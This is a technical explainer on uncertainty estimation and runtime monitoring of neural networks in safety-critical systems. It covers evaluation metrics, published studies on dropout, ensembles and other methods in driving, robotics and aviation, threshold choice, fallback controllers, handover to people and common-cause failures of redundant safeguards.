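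Two copies are enough here because a transient fault is unlikely to recur when the calculation is repeated. The halves run slightly out of step, so a brief disturbance to both is less likely to cause the same error in each. Tedeschi and colleagues use triple redundancy only for the controller, which is small but can disrupt the whole calculation if it fails. Error-correcting codes protect the connection to memory.

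In redundancy mode, half of the array repeats the work of the other half. This reduced the number of faulty executions by 96% in simulated fault injection on the detailed circuit design, but it also reduces throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%. The complete design needs 15% more chip area than the unprotected version. For less critical tasks, such as filtering images of the Earth, the chip can use the halves separately, with losses of only 5% in throughput and 11% in energy efficiency. A satellite can therefore reserve redundancy mode for tasks such as collision avoidance.

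These figures describe how well the chip handles random hardware faults, for which functional-safety standards set separate targets. Because the two halves are identical, they share the network's own mistakes. A mismatch between them must therefore come from the hardware, so repeating the calculation is a sensible response. High uncertainty, by contrast, has many possible causes, and repeating the calculation helps only if a transient fault caused it.

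## How well does uncertainty predict wrong outputs and system failures?

On hardware that works correctly, an uncertainty estimate should be high when the network is wrong and low when it is right. Researchers have mostly tested this on image classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong. It is harder to test on cars and robots, because many wrong outputs do no harm and some accidents result from a series of outputs that each looked acceptable.

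### How to measure a monitor

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 900 right. A monitor rejects the 200 images with the highest uncertainty and accepts the rest.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 780 | 120 |
| Wrong | 20 | 80 |

The monitor detected 80 of the 100 errors, so its detection rate, or recall, is 80%. It also rejected 120 of the 900 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 13%. Of its 200 alarms, 80 pointed to real errors, so its precision is 40%.

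The 20 wrong answers that the monitor accepted matter most for safety. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) calls their share of all inputs the remaining error rate, which is 2% here. The remaining accuracy rate is the share of all inputs that got a right answer the monitor accepted, which is 78%. Among accepted answers alone, the error rate is 20/800, or 2.5%. A monitor that rejected everything would have a remaining error rate of zero but also a remaining accuracy rate of zero, so the two rates should be read together.

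All these figures change with the threshold. A risk–coverage curve shows the results for every threshold by plotting the error rate among accepted answers (the risk) against the share of inputs accepted (the coverage). Coverage has a different meaning for error detectors and conformal sets. If the uncertainty is informative, the risk falls as the monitor accepts fewer inputs, whereas rejecting inputs at random gives a flat curve.

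AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong outputs have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The wrong output has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An uncertainty score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

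AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so it can make a monitor look better than it would be in use. A monitor that flags 95% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones has an AUROC of about 0.95. But if one output in 1,000 is wrong, about 98% of the outputs it flags are correct.

Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, involves no threshold. For n outputs sorted into groups by confidence, it is

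ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in group b. If 600 outputs have an average confidence of 0.95 and 93% of them are right, while 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 60% of them are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052.

### Well calibrated and confidently wrong

A perfectly calibrated network still makes confident errors. If it makes 10,000 predictions with 99% confidence, about 100 of them are wrong. A network that makes one prediction per frame from a camera running at 30 frames per second makes 10,000 predictions in under six minutes.

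Averaging over predictions with similar confidence can also hide a weakness. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 people as pedestrians, each with 90% confidence. It is correct for 98% of the 800 who are walking but only 58% of the 200 who use wheelchairs. Overall it is correct for 900 of the 1,000, so its calibration error is zero, although its confidence is far too high for wheelchair users.

Recalibrating confidence values without changing their order can reduce the calibration error to almost zero, but it does not make them better at distinguishing wrong outputs from correct ones. The same outputs remain the most uncertain, so the AUROC and the risk–coverage curve do not change.

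### Early tests on image classifiers

Henne and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, compared five methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Four were the plain softmax score, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes, an ensemble of seven networks and an evidential network. The fifth, learned confidence, gives the network a second output c between 0 and 1. During training, the loss uses a mixture of the network's answer p and the correct answer y,

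p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y

so a low c gives the network a hint, at the price of a penalty proportional to −ln c. Most tests used a six-layer network, but learned confidence used the larger VGG16, where it worked better, so the comparison was not entirely like for like.

The ensemble gave the best overall combination of remaining error and remaining accuracy on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a stricter threshold could cut the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2%, but with a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. The monitor then rejects 23% of all images, of which roughly 10 percentage points are wrong outputs and 13 are correct ones. On the digits, the methods differed by only a few images. On the traffic signs, softmax performed close to dropout and learned confidence, although the other methods could reach a lower remaining error.

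Learned confidence came second on CIFAR-10 despite being badly calibrated. It often gave low confidence to right answers, but it gave even lower confidence to most wrong ones, and a monitor needs only that difference to flag likely errors.

With VGG16, Henne and colleagues found almost no variance between dropout passes on any of the datasets, even after adding more dropout layers. They suspect that such a large network learns many redundant paths to the same answer on these fairly easy images. A monitor based on that variance would not flag an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

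In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) tested eleven monitors, of which three used the softmax scores of a single network, four used dropout passes and four used ensembles. They set each threshold on ordinary held-out images so that the monitor would reject a chosen share of correct answers, for example 10%. They applied the same threshold to new images, some ordinary and some corrupted. The table shows results for the simplest monitor, which uses the highest softmax score.

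| Task | Images | Accuracy without monitor | Accuracy of accepted answers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 96% | 99% | 88% |
| | Corrupted | 74% | 96% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 82% | 90% | 80% |
| | Corrupted | 82% | 89% | 81% |
| European traffic signs | Ordinary | 81% | 97% | 75% |
| | Corrupted | 79% | 97% | 70% |
| ImageNet (average of 8 networks) | Ordinary | 74% | 84% | 79% |
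| | Corrupted | 50% | 75% | 54% |

The corruptions barely affected accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, so only the digits and ImageNet tested the monitor under a serious change of conditions. On the corrupted digits, the monitor reduced the share of images that were misclassified and accepted from 26% to about 2% by rejecting more than half of all the images, including many that the network had classified correctly. On corrupted ImageNet images, a quarter of the accepted answers were still wrong. A threshold that works on ordinary images therefore doesn't guarantee the same error rate or fallback workload when conditions change.

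### The choice of score matters as much as the method

Weiss and Tonella ranked the eleven monitors on the three tasks for which they trained ensembles. Ensembles that measured uncertainty by the share of members that disagreed with the majority had the best average rank, 3.9, while ensembles that used mutual information had the worst, 7.8. A single network's highest softmax score ranked 5.1, ahead of all four dropout monitors, which ranged from 5.8 to 6.4. On ImageNet, where they used existing networks and had no ensembles, the best dropout monitor was slightly ahead of softmax.

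In theory, mutual information isolates epistemic uncertainty, which should rise on unfamiliar images. On corrupted ImageNet images, with the threshold set to reject only 1% of correct predictions, using mutual information between dropout passes accepted 93% of images and raised accuracy on the accepted images from 50% to 52%. Using the softmax score raised it to 61% but accepted only 79% of images.

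The rankings also depend on how Weiss and Tonella combined accuracy and acceptance. They used the harmonic mean,

S = 2·a·c / (a + c)

where a is the accuracy of accepted answers and c is the share accepted. On corrupted digits, at the 10% setting, the ensemble that counted disagreeing members had an accuracy of 91% and accepted 65%, for a score of 0.76. The ensemble with mutual information had an accuracy of 98% and accepted 42%, for a score of 0.59. The first was the best monitor by this measure and the second was the worst, yet the first let through about seven times as many wrong answers. For a system with a safe and cheap fallback, the order should be reversed.

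Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, found a similar dependence in a more controlled comparison. They represented the uncertainty in one fixed collection of predictions in two ways, as a distribution over predictions and as a range of probabilities for each class, and tested three uncertainty measures with each. Neither representation was consistently better, because the result depended on the measure. The differences were clearer in detecting unfamiliar inputs than in rejecting wrong answers, so a result on one task may not hold for the other.

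### A fault type the network never saw

Corrupted images still belong to a known class, so a harder test uses inputs for which every available answer is wrong. Jin, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks*, studied a network that diagnoses faults in a large water-cooled chiller from 16 sensor measurements. They trained it on normal operation and on severe cases of six faults, such as a refrigerant leak or a fouled condenser. They left out a seventh fault, excess oil, then tested the network on it.

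The dropout classifier flagged only 13.3% of the data from excess oil, a fault it had not learned, as abnormal. That is about twice its false-alarm rate of 6.4% on normal data. It flagged every severe case of the faults it had learned and about half of their mildest cases.

Jin and colleagues then added a decoder, a second branch that reconstructs measurements from normal operation using the network's internal features. With it, the classifier flagged 99.9% of the excess-oil data and slightly less of the normal data than before. They explain that ordinary classification training can discard the information that would reveal excess oil, and that running more dropout passes would not recover it.

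In a similar test with handwritten digits, the plain dropout classifier flagged 99.8% of unseen digits. The method's performance on one kind of unseen input is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another. These tests also counted an unseen digit as detected if the network confidently classified it as one of the known "fault" digits, so an alarm did not require uncertainty. In a plant, such an alarm would bring a technician, who might then look for the wrong fault.

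### When does a wrong output become a failure?

If a detector misses a pedestrian on the far pavement for one frame, the car need not do anything differently. If it misses a pedestrian stepping off the kerb for a full second, the car may hit them. A benchmark that counts missed boxes could give the first miss the same weight as each frame of the second.

Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, argue that safety requirements should determine which errors count. Mistaking a pedestrian for a car is different from the reverse, and a 5° error in an object's estimated direction may be harmless when a 10° error is not. They recommend listing the errors that matter and measuring what share of them the monitor detects. Developers then don't have to check whether an uncertainty of 0.3 is "correct", which is nearly impossible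 because nobody can observe the true uncertainty. The remaining difficulty is making sure the list includes the errors that lead to accidents.

Some failures build up from small errors. At 30 miles per hour, a car pointed half a degree away from the lane's direction drifts sideways by about 12 centimetres a second, or more than a metre in ten seconds. If all the networks in an ensemble share a small steering bias, they agree on every frame while the car leaves its lane, so measuring their disagreement would not reveal the drift. Limits on the car's position or its distance to the lane marking could detect it.

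*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) describes failed robot runs in which uncertainty is low at most steps but spikes briefly when the trouble starts. It therefore replaces the usual average over a run with the maximum over a sliding window. For example, if a failed run of 300 steps has an uncertainty of 0.1 except for ten steps at 2.0, its average is only 0.16. That is lower than the average of a successful run that stays at 0.2, even though the failed run's maximum is ten times as high.

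### Predicting when a driving network will leave the road

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested how well monitors predict failures of the whole vehicle. They used NVIDIA's DAVE-2, a network that steers a simulated car along a track using camera images, and trained it only in sunny weather. The test covered 265 failures from existing sets of simulations, and the monitors received only images from before the car left the track. Some failures happened in extreme conditions such as snow at night, some in milder rain, fog or snow, and some in sunshine because the developers had deliberately trained the network badly.

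The monitor compared the highest uncertainty in each one-second window with a threshold set on normal sunny driving. The table shows the share of failures detected, then the share of alarms that were correct, both averaged over the results for one, two and three seconds before the failure. SelfOracle and ThirdEye are earlier monitors. SelfOracle checks how well a separate network can reconstruct the camera image, and ThirdEye uses maps of which parts of the image the driving network attends to.

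| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Badly trained networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% | 92% / 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% | 94% / 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% | 94% / 96% |
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% | 79% / 60% |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% | 88% / 24% |

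Dropout and the ensembles detected similar shares of failures, but on average 63% of dropout's alarms were false, compared with 22% for the ensemble of five and 4% for the ensemble of 50. In extreme weather, 58% of the five-network ensemble's alarms were false, so the paper's summary claim that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms does not hold in general. SelfOracle did better than that ensemble in extreme weather, where the images look abnormal, but it missed many failures of the badly trained networks, which occurred on ordinary sunny images.

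Both methods detected fewer failures when they had to predict them further ahead. The ensemble of five detected every failure one second ahead, 97% two seconds ahead and 84% three seconds ahead. Dropout with 32 passes detected 98%, 95% and 83% at the same intervals. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour. The car travels about 40 metres in that time.

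More dropout passes did not help. With 32, 64 and 128 passes, the average detection rate was 92%, 89% and 88%, and the share of alarms that were correct stayed at 36% or 37%. The time per image rose from 13.6 to 46.9 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 milliseconds for the ensemble of five.

They also tried dropout rates from 5% to 35%, and the three best dropout monitors all used 5%. Networks with rates above 40% could not finish a lap. A higher rate worsens the driving and increases the spread on ordinary images as well as difficult ones, which raises the threshold.

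These figures probably overstate how well all the monitors perform, because Grewal and colleagues report each one at the confidence level that worked best on these failures. At those levels, the expected false-alarm rate in normal driving was 1% for dropout and 0.1% for the ensembles. If each one-second window can raise its own alarm, that is about 36 false alarms per hour on a sunny road for dropout and 4 for the ensembles. The track had no other traffic, so the results apply to lane keeping and not to the earlier pedestrian examples.

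### Has the ranking of methods held?

Studies before 2025 usually concluded that ensembles beat dropout, especially as conditions differed more from the training data. Newer studies mostly agree that ensembles are a strong choice but give less support to a fixed ranking of methods.

A network trained on medical images from one hospital may perform poorly on images from another. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) trained a network on one public collection to mark which pixels belong to a tumour, and tested it on a separate one. Accuracy fell substantially on the new collection, but higher uncertainty still went with lower accuracy. Ensembles, with or without dropout inside them, were better calibrated than dropout alone.

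Test-time augmentation is an alternative to dropout. It runs the network on altered copies of an image, such as flipped ones, and measures how much the answers differ. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that dropout gained little beyond 20 to 30 passes and marked large regions as somewhat uncertain instead of locating the errors. Augmentation showed disagreement along boundaries and thin blood vessels, where errors are common. But *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that the ranking of the two methods depends on the amount of computation allowed. Its main comparison gave both the same amount, and giving dropout many more passes could produce a tie or reverse the ranking. Rules learned on one dataset for sending cases to an expert also transferred only partly to others.

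With little training data, the comparison between dropout and ensembles is unstable. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small regression networks on 50 random subsets of each size and scored the accuracy and spread of their predictions together. On artificial data, the probability that dropout was better than the ensemble was 1.4% with 30 training examples and practically 100% with 50. On building energy-efficiency data, it was practically 100% with 50 examples and only 1.9% with 200. A comparison based on a single training set could therefore have favoured either method. The training and test data came from the same pool, so the study does not address distribution shift.

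*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) also questions whether ensembles should be the default. It used a network to replace slow simulations of a car's bumper beam in a crash. Dropout with learned rates needed only one training run, and its intervals contained the correct result in all five held-out simulations, although an ensemble of ten gave more accurate predictions. Five simulations are few, and wide intervals can contain the correct result without separating reliable predictions from unreliable ones. The study gives a reason to test dropout on similar smooth problems, but little reason to expect the same results in road driving.

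Ensembles remain competitive for large robot models but require a lot of computation. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a sequence of movements. These models refine random noise into an action step by step. The method measures how much separately trained models disagree about each refinement, giving more weight to the later steps. In simulation and on real robots, it detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. Römer and colleagues also note that an unfamiliar camera image is not by itself a reliable sign of failure, since these models can often cope with new scenes.

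A single model may provide much of the same information. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) added a distance-based score to SmolVLA, a robot model, without retraining it. The score is close to 0 when a situation matches a training demonstration and close to 1 when it is far from all of them. On simulated household tasks, the score predicted task failures about as well as the disagreement between two models did, and was up to 50 times faster to compute. A larger ensemble might have done better, but few developers could afford to train one.

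Driving results on newer models are less encouraging than those from the 2024 simulator study. *Centaur* (2025) tests a network that plans a car's path directly from sensor data. The best uncertainty score identified 62.8% of the frames in which the plan would fail, and in one example the network had low uncertainty about a wrong plan. The two studies' tasks and definitions of failure differ too much to attribute the gap to the newer network, but the gap is a reason not to assume that the simulator study's detection rates above 90% will hold elsewhere.

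Chance also limits what such tests can measure. Keller and colleagues found that their household tasks mainly tested whether a score could distinguish well-covered tasks from poorly covered ones. Within a task, a robot may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from the same starting position. If it fails 40% of the time from half of the starting positions and 30% of the time from the rest, even a score equal to the true probability of failure would have an AUROC of only about 0.55. To compare monitors within a task, researchers need to repeat each situation many times or change the conditions enough to clearly affect the outcome.

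## What should a system do when its uncertainty is high?

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system might discard the output and wait for the next frame, rely on another sensor, act more cautiously, switch to a simpler controller, or hand over to a person. Skipping a frame does almost no harm, while an emergency stop on a busy road may cause a collision. The choice of response therefore depends on how often the monitor raises an alarm.

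### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a detector is wrong on 1% of frames, and its monitor flags 80% of the errors but also 5% of the correct frames. Out of 10,000 frames, the detector gets 100 wrong and 9,900 right. The monitor flags 80 of the wrong frames and 495 of the right ones, a total of 575, or 5.75% of all frames. Only about 14% of the flagged frames are errors. The system accepts the other 9,425 frames, of which 20 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted frames is about 0.21%.

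At 30 frames per second, this monitor raises about 1.7 alarms every second, and six out of seven are false. A car could skip the flagged frames, but it could not brake hard at each one. The developer can raise the uncertainty threshold to get fewer alarms or lower it to catch more errors. The table compares the setting above with two invented ones.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Correct frames flagged | All frames flagged | Alarms that are real | Accepted frames that are wrong |
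|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% | 1.59% | 38% | 0.41% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 5.75% | 14% | 0.21% |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 20.75% | 4.6% | 0.06% |

A lower threshold makes the accepted frames safer but reduces availability, the share of time that the system can do its normal job. As the threshold falls, each additional error caught also brings more false alarms. Moving from the high to the middle threshold catches 20 more errors per 10,000 frames and adds 396 false alarms, about 20 for each error. Moving from the middle to the low threshold catches 15 more errors and adds 1,485 false alarms, or 99 for each error. That may be worthwhile if the response is to consult a second sensor, but 99 needless emergency stops would probably do more harm than one wrong frame.

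*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) measured the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Reachability analysis calculates every starting position from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway, and a monitor learned to recognise images from those positions. At one airport not in the training data, a stricter threshold raised the share of dangerous images flagged from 99.4% to 99.9%, but overall accuracy fell from 84.8% to 72.3% because the monitor also flagged many more safe images.

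Developers must choose a threshold without knowing how many errors it will catch in use. Weiss and Tonella set their thresholds by false alarms alone because the errors seen in testing may not represent future ones. In the example, developers therefore choose the 5% but can only estimate the 80%.

Requiring three flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms. If frames were independent, the 5% false alarm rate would fall to 0.0125%, or about one every four and a half minutes. But the monitor would flag all of the first three frames of a lasting error only 51% of the time. Real frames are not independent, so the actual reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

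*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of systems that plan a car's path directly from sensor data, notes that an overly cautious monitor can make the car freeze, while an overly permissive one filters out very little.

### Responses that keep the system running

Discarding a frame works if the cause is brief, such as glare on the lens or a transient bit flip. The system needs a recent good output and an estimate of how the scene has moved since. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a car travels 0.8 metres between frames. But in fog the next frame will be no better, and after a second of discarded frames the car has driven 25 metres on old information. A design that discards frames therefore needs a limit on how long it does so before switching to another response.

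Another sensor can help if it measures the same quantity and works in conditions where the camera is unreliable. In the reachability study, the network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. When the monitor flags an image, the system takes these two values from a simulated GPS signal instead and steers by the same rule. Another fallback slows the aircraft down.

A system can also combine its sensors continuously, giving less weight to whichever is more uncertain. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) does this for aircraft landing, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for merging measurements over time. In the simplest case, with two estimates x₁ and x₂ that have variances v₁ and v₂, the combined estimate is

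(x₁/v₁ + x₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

Suppose the camera places the aircraft 2 metres to the right of the centre line with a variance of 1, and GPS places it 4 metres to the right with a variance of 4. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives a combined estimate of 2.4 metres. If fog raises the camera's variance to 16, the combined estimate becomes 3.6 metres, much closer to the GPS value. This method needs no threshold, but it does need well-calibrated variances. If the camera is wrong and its variance stays at 1, its error dominates the result.

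Acting more cautiously usually means slowing down or leaving more space. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) presents SIGMA, a driving system that enlarges each obstacle in its plan according to how uncertain the obstacle's position is. If position errors follow a bell curve, a margin of 2.33 standard deviations keeps the chance of an overlap on that side to 1%. The margin is 0.7 metres for a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, but 2.3 metres for a standard deviation of 1 metre, which may leave no way through a narrow street. SIGMA can then query a slower model in the cloud, but only does so if a simulation indicates that the answer would improve the plan. In simulated driving, this reduced unnecessary cloud use and raised the success rate. *SUPER-AD* (2025) also feeds uncertainty into the planner to keep the planned path on the road, instead of raising an alarm.

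Caution works well when uncertainty is aleatoric, because a car that slows down gets a closer look at an ambiguous figure before it has to decide. It is less reliable when uncertainty is epistemic, because a network with no sound basis for its plan may also choose the wrong way to be careful. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) treats the two separately at simulated intersections with blocked views. Its driving system uses aleatoric uncertainty to balance risk against travel time, and epistemic uncertainty to recognise situations outside its training, where its decisions should not be trusted.

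### Dropout in an aircraft-separation controller

Run-time dropout can also change what a system does without raising an alarm. *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) added it to a network that keeps aircraft apart by adjusting their speeds. The network had learned through reinforcement learning, by trial and error in simulation. Each aircraft uses its own copy, which chooses every 12 seconds whether to slow down, keep its speed or accelerate. Aircraft that come within 3 nautical miles of each other are in conflict.

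Guo and colleagues trained the network on one simple layout of air routes and tested it on three others, B, C and D, without further training. The dropout version ran five passes with a dropout rate of 0.2 in two hidden layers. Each pass selected an action, and the aircraft then chose among these actions at random, with probability proportional to the number of passes that selected each one. Another version added small random errors to five copies of the input and took a majority vote. A combined version ran the dropout passes on every noisy copy. The table shows the number of aircraft that left the airspace without a conflict, averaged over 50 simulations.

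| Layout | Original network | With dropout | With noisy inputs | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 27.21 | 28.60 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 30.00 | 29.93 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 26.20 | 25.40 | 25.05 |

Guo and colleagues do not give the number of aircraft per simulation, but an average of exactly 30.00 suggests it was 30. If so, dropout reduced the number of aircraft in conflict from 5.4 to 2.8 in layout B, from 4.3 to zero in C and from 6.5 to 3.8 in D. Using both additions was never better than using the more effective one alone. The benefit was largest in dense traffic, where both together raised the score in layout C from 18.80 to 29.20.

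These are substantial gains for very little computation, and 12 seconds is ample time for five passes. But they do not show that dropout detected dangerous situations, because the system never compared the disagreement between passes with a threshold, and it did not alert anyone or increase the spacing when the passes disagreed. The randomness may have helped in another way, for example by preventing two identical controllers from making the same choice as they approached an intersection. Guo and colleagues did not compare dropout with simple random variation in the actions. A drawback of the random choice is that if four passes favour slowing down and one favours accelerating, the aircraft accelerates one time in five.

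### Switching to a simpler controller

A system can respond to high uncertainty by taking control away from the network. The usual design for this is called Simplex, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it, a learned controller operates the system while a monitor checks that the conditions for relying on it still hold. When they no longer hold, control passes to a safe controller that performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify.

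NVIDIA describes a similar arrangement in its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, in which a conventional safety system runs in parallel with a learned one. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), the company's chief executive said that the car returns to a "simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low. In *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the learned controller acts only if uncertainty is low and it is also expected to outperform a baseline controller.

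Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, tested a fallback of this kind in simulated traffic. Ten networks each estimate the value of every possible action, such as crossing first or following another car. The system rules out any action for which the standard deviation of these estimates exceeds 20% of their mean. If no action remains, the car gives way, braking at up to 10 m/s², twice its normal limit.

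The rule eliminated all collisions in 100 test runs with traffic like that used in training. It also prevented most collisions when the other cars drove at up to 20 metres per second, compared with 8 to 12 in training. But Hoel and colleagues chose the 20% limit after looking at uncertainty in test runs with familiar traffic, so the result for that traffic is not an independent test. The simulator also gave the car the exact positions and speeds of the other vehicles, which a real car would have to estimate.

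A fallback can also be out of reach when the monitor raises an alarm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) considers a delivery drone that lands if its vision fails. Landing on a busy road would create a new hazard, so the paper's controller plans two routes at every step, one to the destination and one to a recovery set, a set of states in which the drone can stay safe without its camera. In a simulated road crossing, the drone slowed down, kept a landing place on the near side within reach, and crossed only when it had found a route to a landing place on the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the camera failed had to land in the road.

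An aircraft cannot stop partway through a landing. In another simulation by Sinha and colleagues, a drone lost its vision while landing and safely climbed away because it had stayed high enough to do so. Another version, designed on the assumption that its vision would always work, crashed.

If a car stops in its lane on a motorway, following traffic may hit it. In Sinha and colleagues' terms, the recovery set includes the hard shoulder but not the middle lane. The car therefore has to keep a route to the shoulder open while everything is still working, for example by not driving alongside a lorry for long. It must also be able to follow that route without the failed network.

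Sinha and colleagues also tested a simulated taxiing aircraft whose fallback was to brake to a stop. The vision network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. They set the monitor's threshold using 100 recorded runs and tested it on 900 new ones. With a risk limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that stopped would have left it without the fallback. The method does not allow the aircraft to resume normal operation after an alarm, and stopping is safe only if no other aircraft needs the runway.

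### Handing over to a person

Handing a decision to a person is easiest when the task can wait, as in most medical imaging. If a clinic used the monitor from the threshold example on 1,000 X-rays a week, about 58 would be referred to a radiologist. A lower threshold would refer about 208 and take more of the radiologist's time, but an unnecessary referral would not endanger a patient the way unnecessary braking can endanger a passenger. Urgent cases are an exception, because a delayed diagnosis can do harm.

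If a driver who is asked to take over needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, a car at 25 metres per second travels 125 metres before anyone is in control. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that automatic emergency braking has to act faster than a person can react, so a person cannot be the fallback. Handing over can work for problems that the car detects early, such as worsening fog, if the car can keep driving safely until the driver responds.

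Remote staff can assist driverless cars, but they may receive many requests at once. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

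The alarms were hard to handle because they were not independent. Suppose each of 500 cars requests help once an hour, and each request takes a minute to answer. On average, about eight operators are busy. If a power cut makes every car request help once every six minutes, the same fleet needs more than 80 operators. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, adds that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

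### How long the estimate takes

Any response to high uncertainty has to begin in time. Twenty dropout passes of 30 milliseconds each, run one after another, take 0.6 seconds, and a car at 25 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time. Braking at 6 m/s², the car then needs another 52 metres to stop. A car that could have stopped just short of a pedestrian without the delay instead hits them at about 13 metres per second, or 48 km/h.

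The car can brake for a detected pedestrian after one pass, without waiting for the uncertainty estimate. The wait for that estimate matters most when the detector misses the pedestrian, because then only the uncertainty alarm can make the car brake.

Running the twenty passes in parallel can bring the total time close to 30 milliseconds if the processor has enough spare capacity and enough memory for twenty sets of intermediate results. Developers can also use dropout only in the last layers. The earlier layers then give the same result on every pass, so the program runs them once and repeats only the last layers. If the earlier layers take 27 milliseconds and the last ones 3, twenty passes take 27 + 20 × 3 = 87 milliseconds, in which the car travels about 2.2 metres. As with ensembles that share early layers, the drawback is that differences between the passes cannot reflect uncertainty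 about the early features.

Methods that need only one pass add less delay. In the reachability study, the monitor and fallback added about 10 milliseconds to each decision, reducing the rate from 33 to 25 decisions per second.

### When safeguards fail together

A system with a slow or unreliable monitor could add a second safeguard, such as a radar that brakes for obstacles. Suppose the monitor and the radar each miss one error in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error one time in a million. But if the same heavy spray can blind the camera and the radar, some of their misses have a common cause. Let p be the probability that one safeguard misses an error and β the share of its misses that come from causes affecting both. The probability that both miss is then approximately

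βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 0.001 and β at 10%, the first term is 0.0001 and the second about 0.0000008. So the two safeguards together miss about one error in 10,000, roughly a hundred times as many as if they failed independently. A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the first term would stay the same. Reducing β to 1% would lower the combined rate to about one in 90,000.

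Two safeguards can also fail together even when no single event disables both. Suppose 1% of errors occur in fog, and each safeguard misses 5% of those errors and about 0.05% of the rest. Each then misses about one error in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss about one error in 40,000, because nearly all the joint misses happen in fog. Multiplying the average rates therefore underestimates the risk whenever the same conditions are hard for both safeguards.

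Dropout passes are an extreme case of shared causes because they use the same image, the same trained weights and usually the same chip. If each pass were wrong on 1% of frames and three passes were independent, a majority vote would be wrong on only about 0.03%. But the passes share the network's learned mistakes, so the vote will be wrong almost as often as a single pass. A safety calculation should therefore not count them as redundant channels. Separately trained networks share less, but in the reachability study an ensemble of five still agreed on wrong estimates at some positions on the runway.

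The monitor and the network it checks can also fail together. *GURU* notes that unfamiliar conditions make uncertainty estimates less reliable just when an independent check matters most. A better second safeguard would use information that the network did not learn from its training images.

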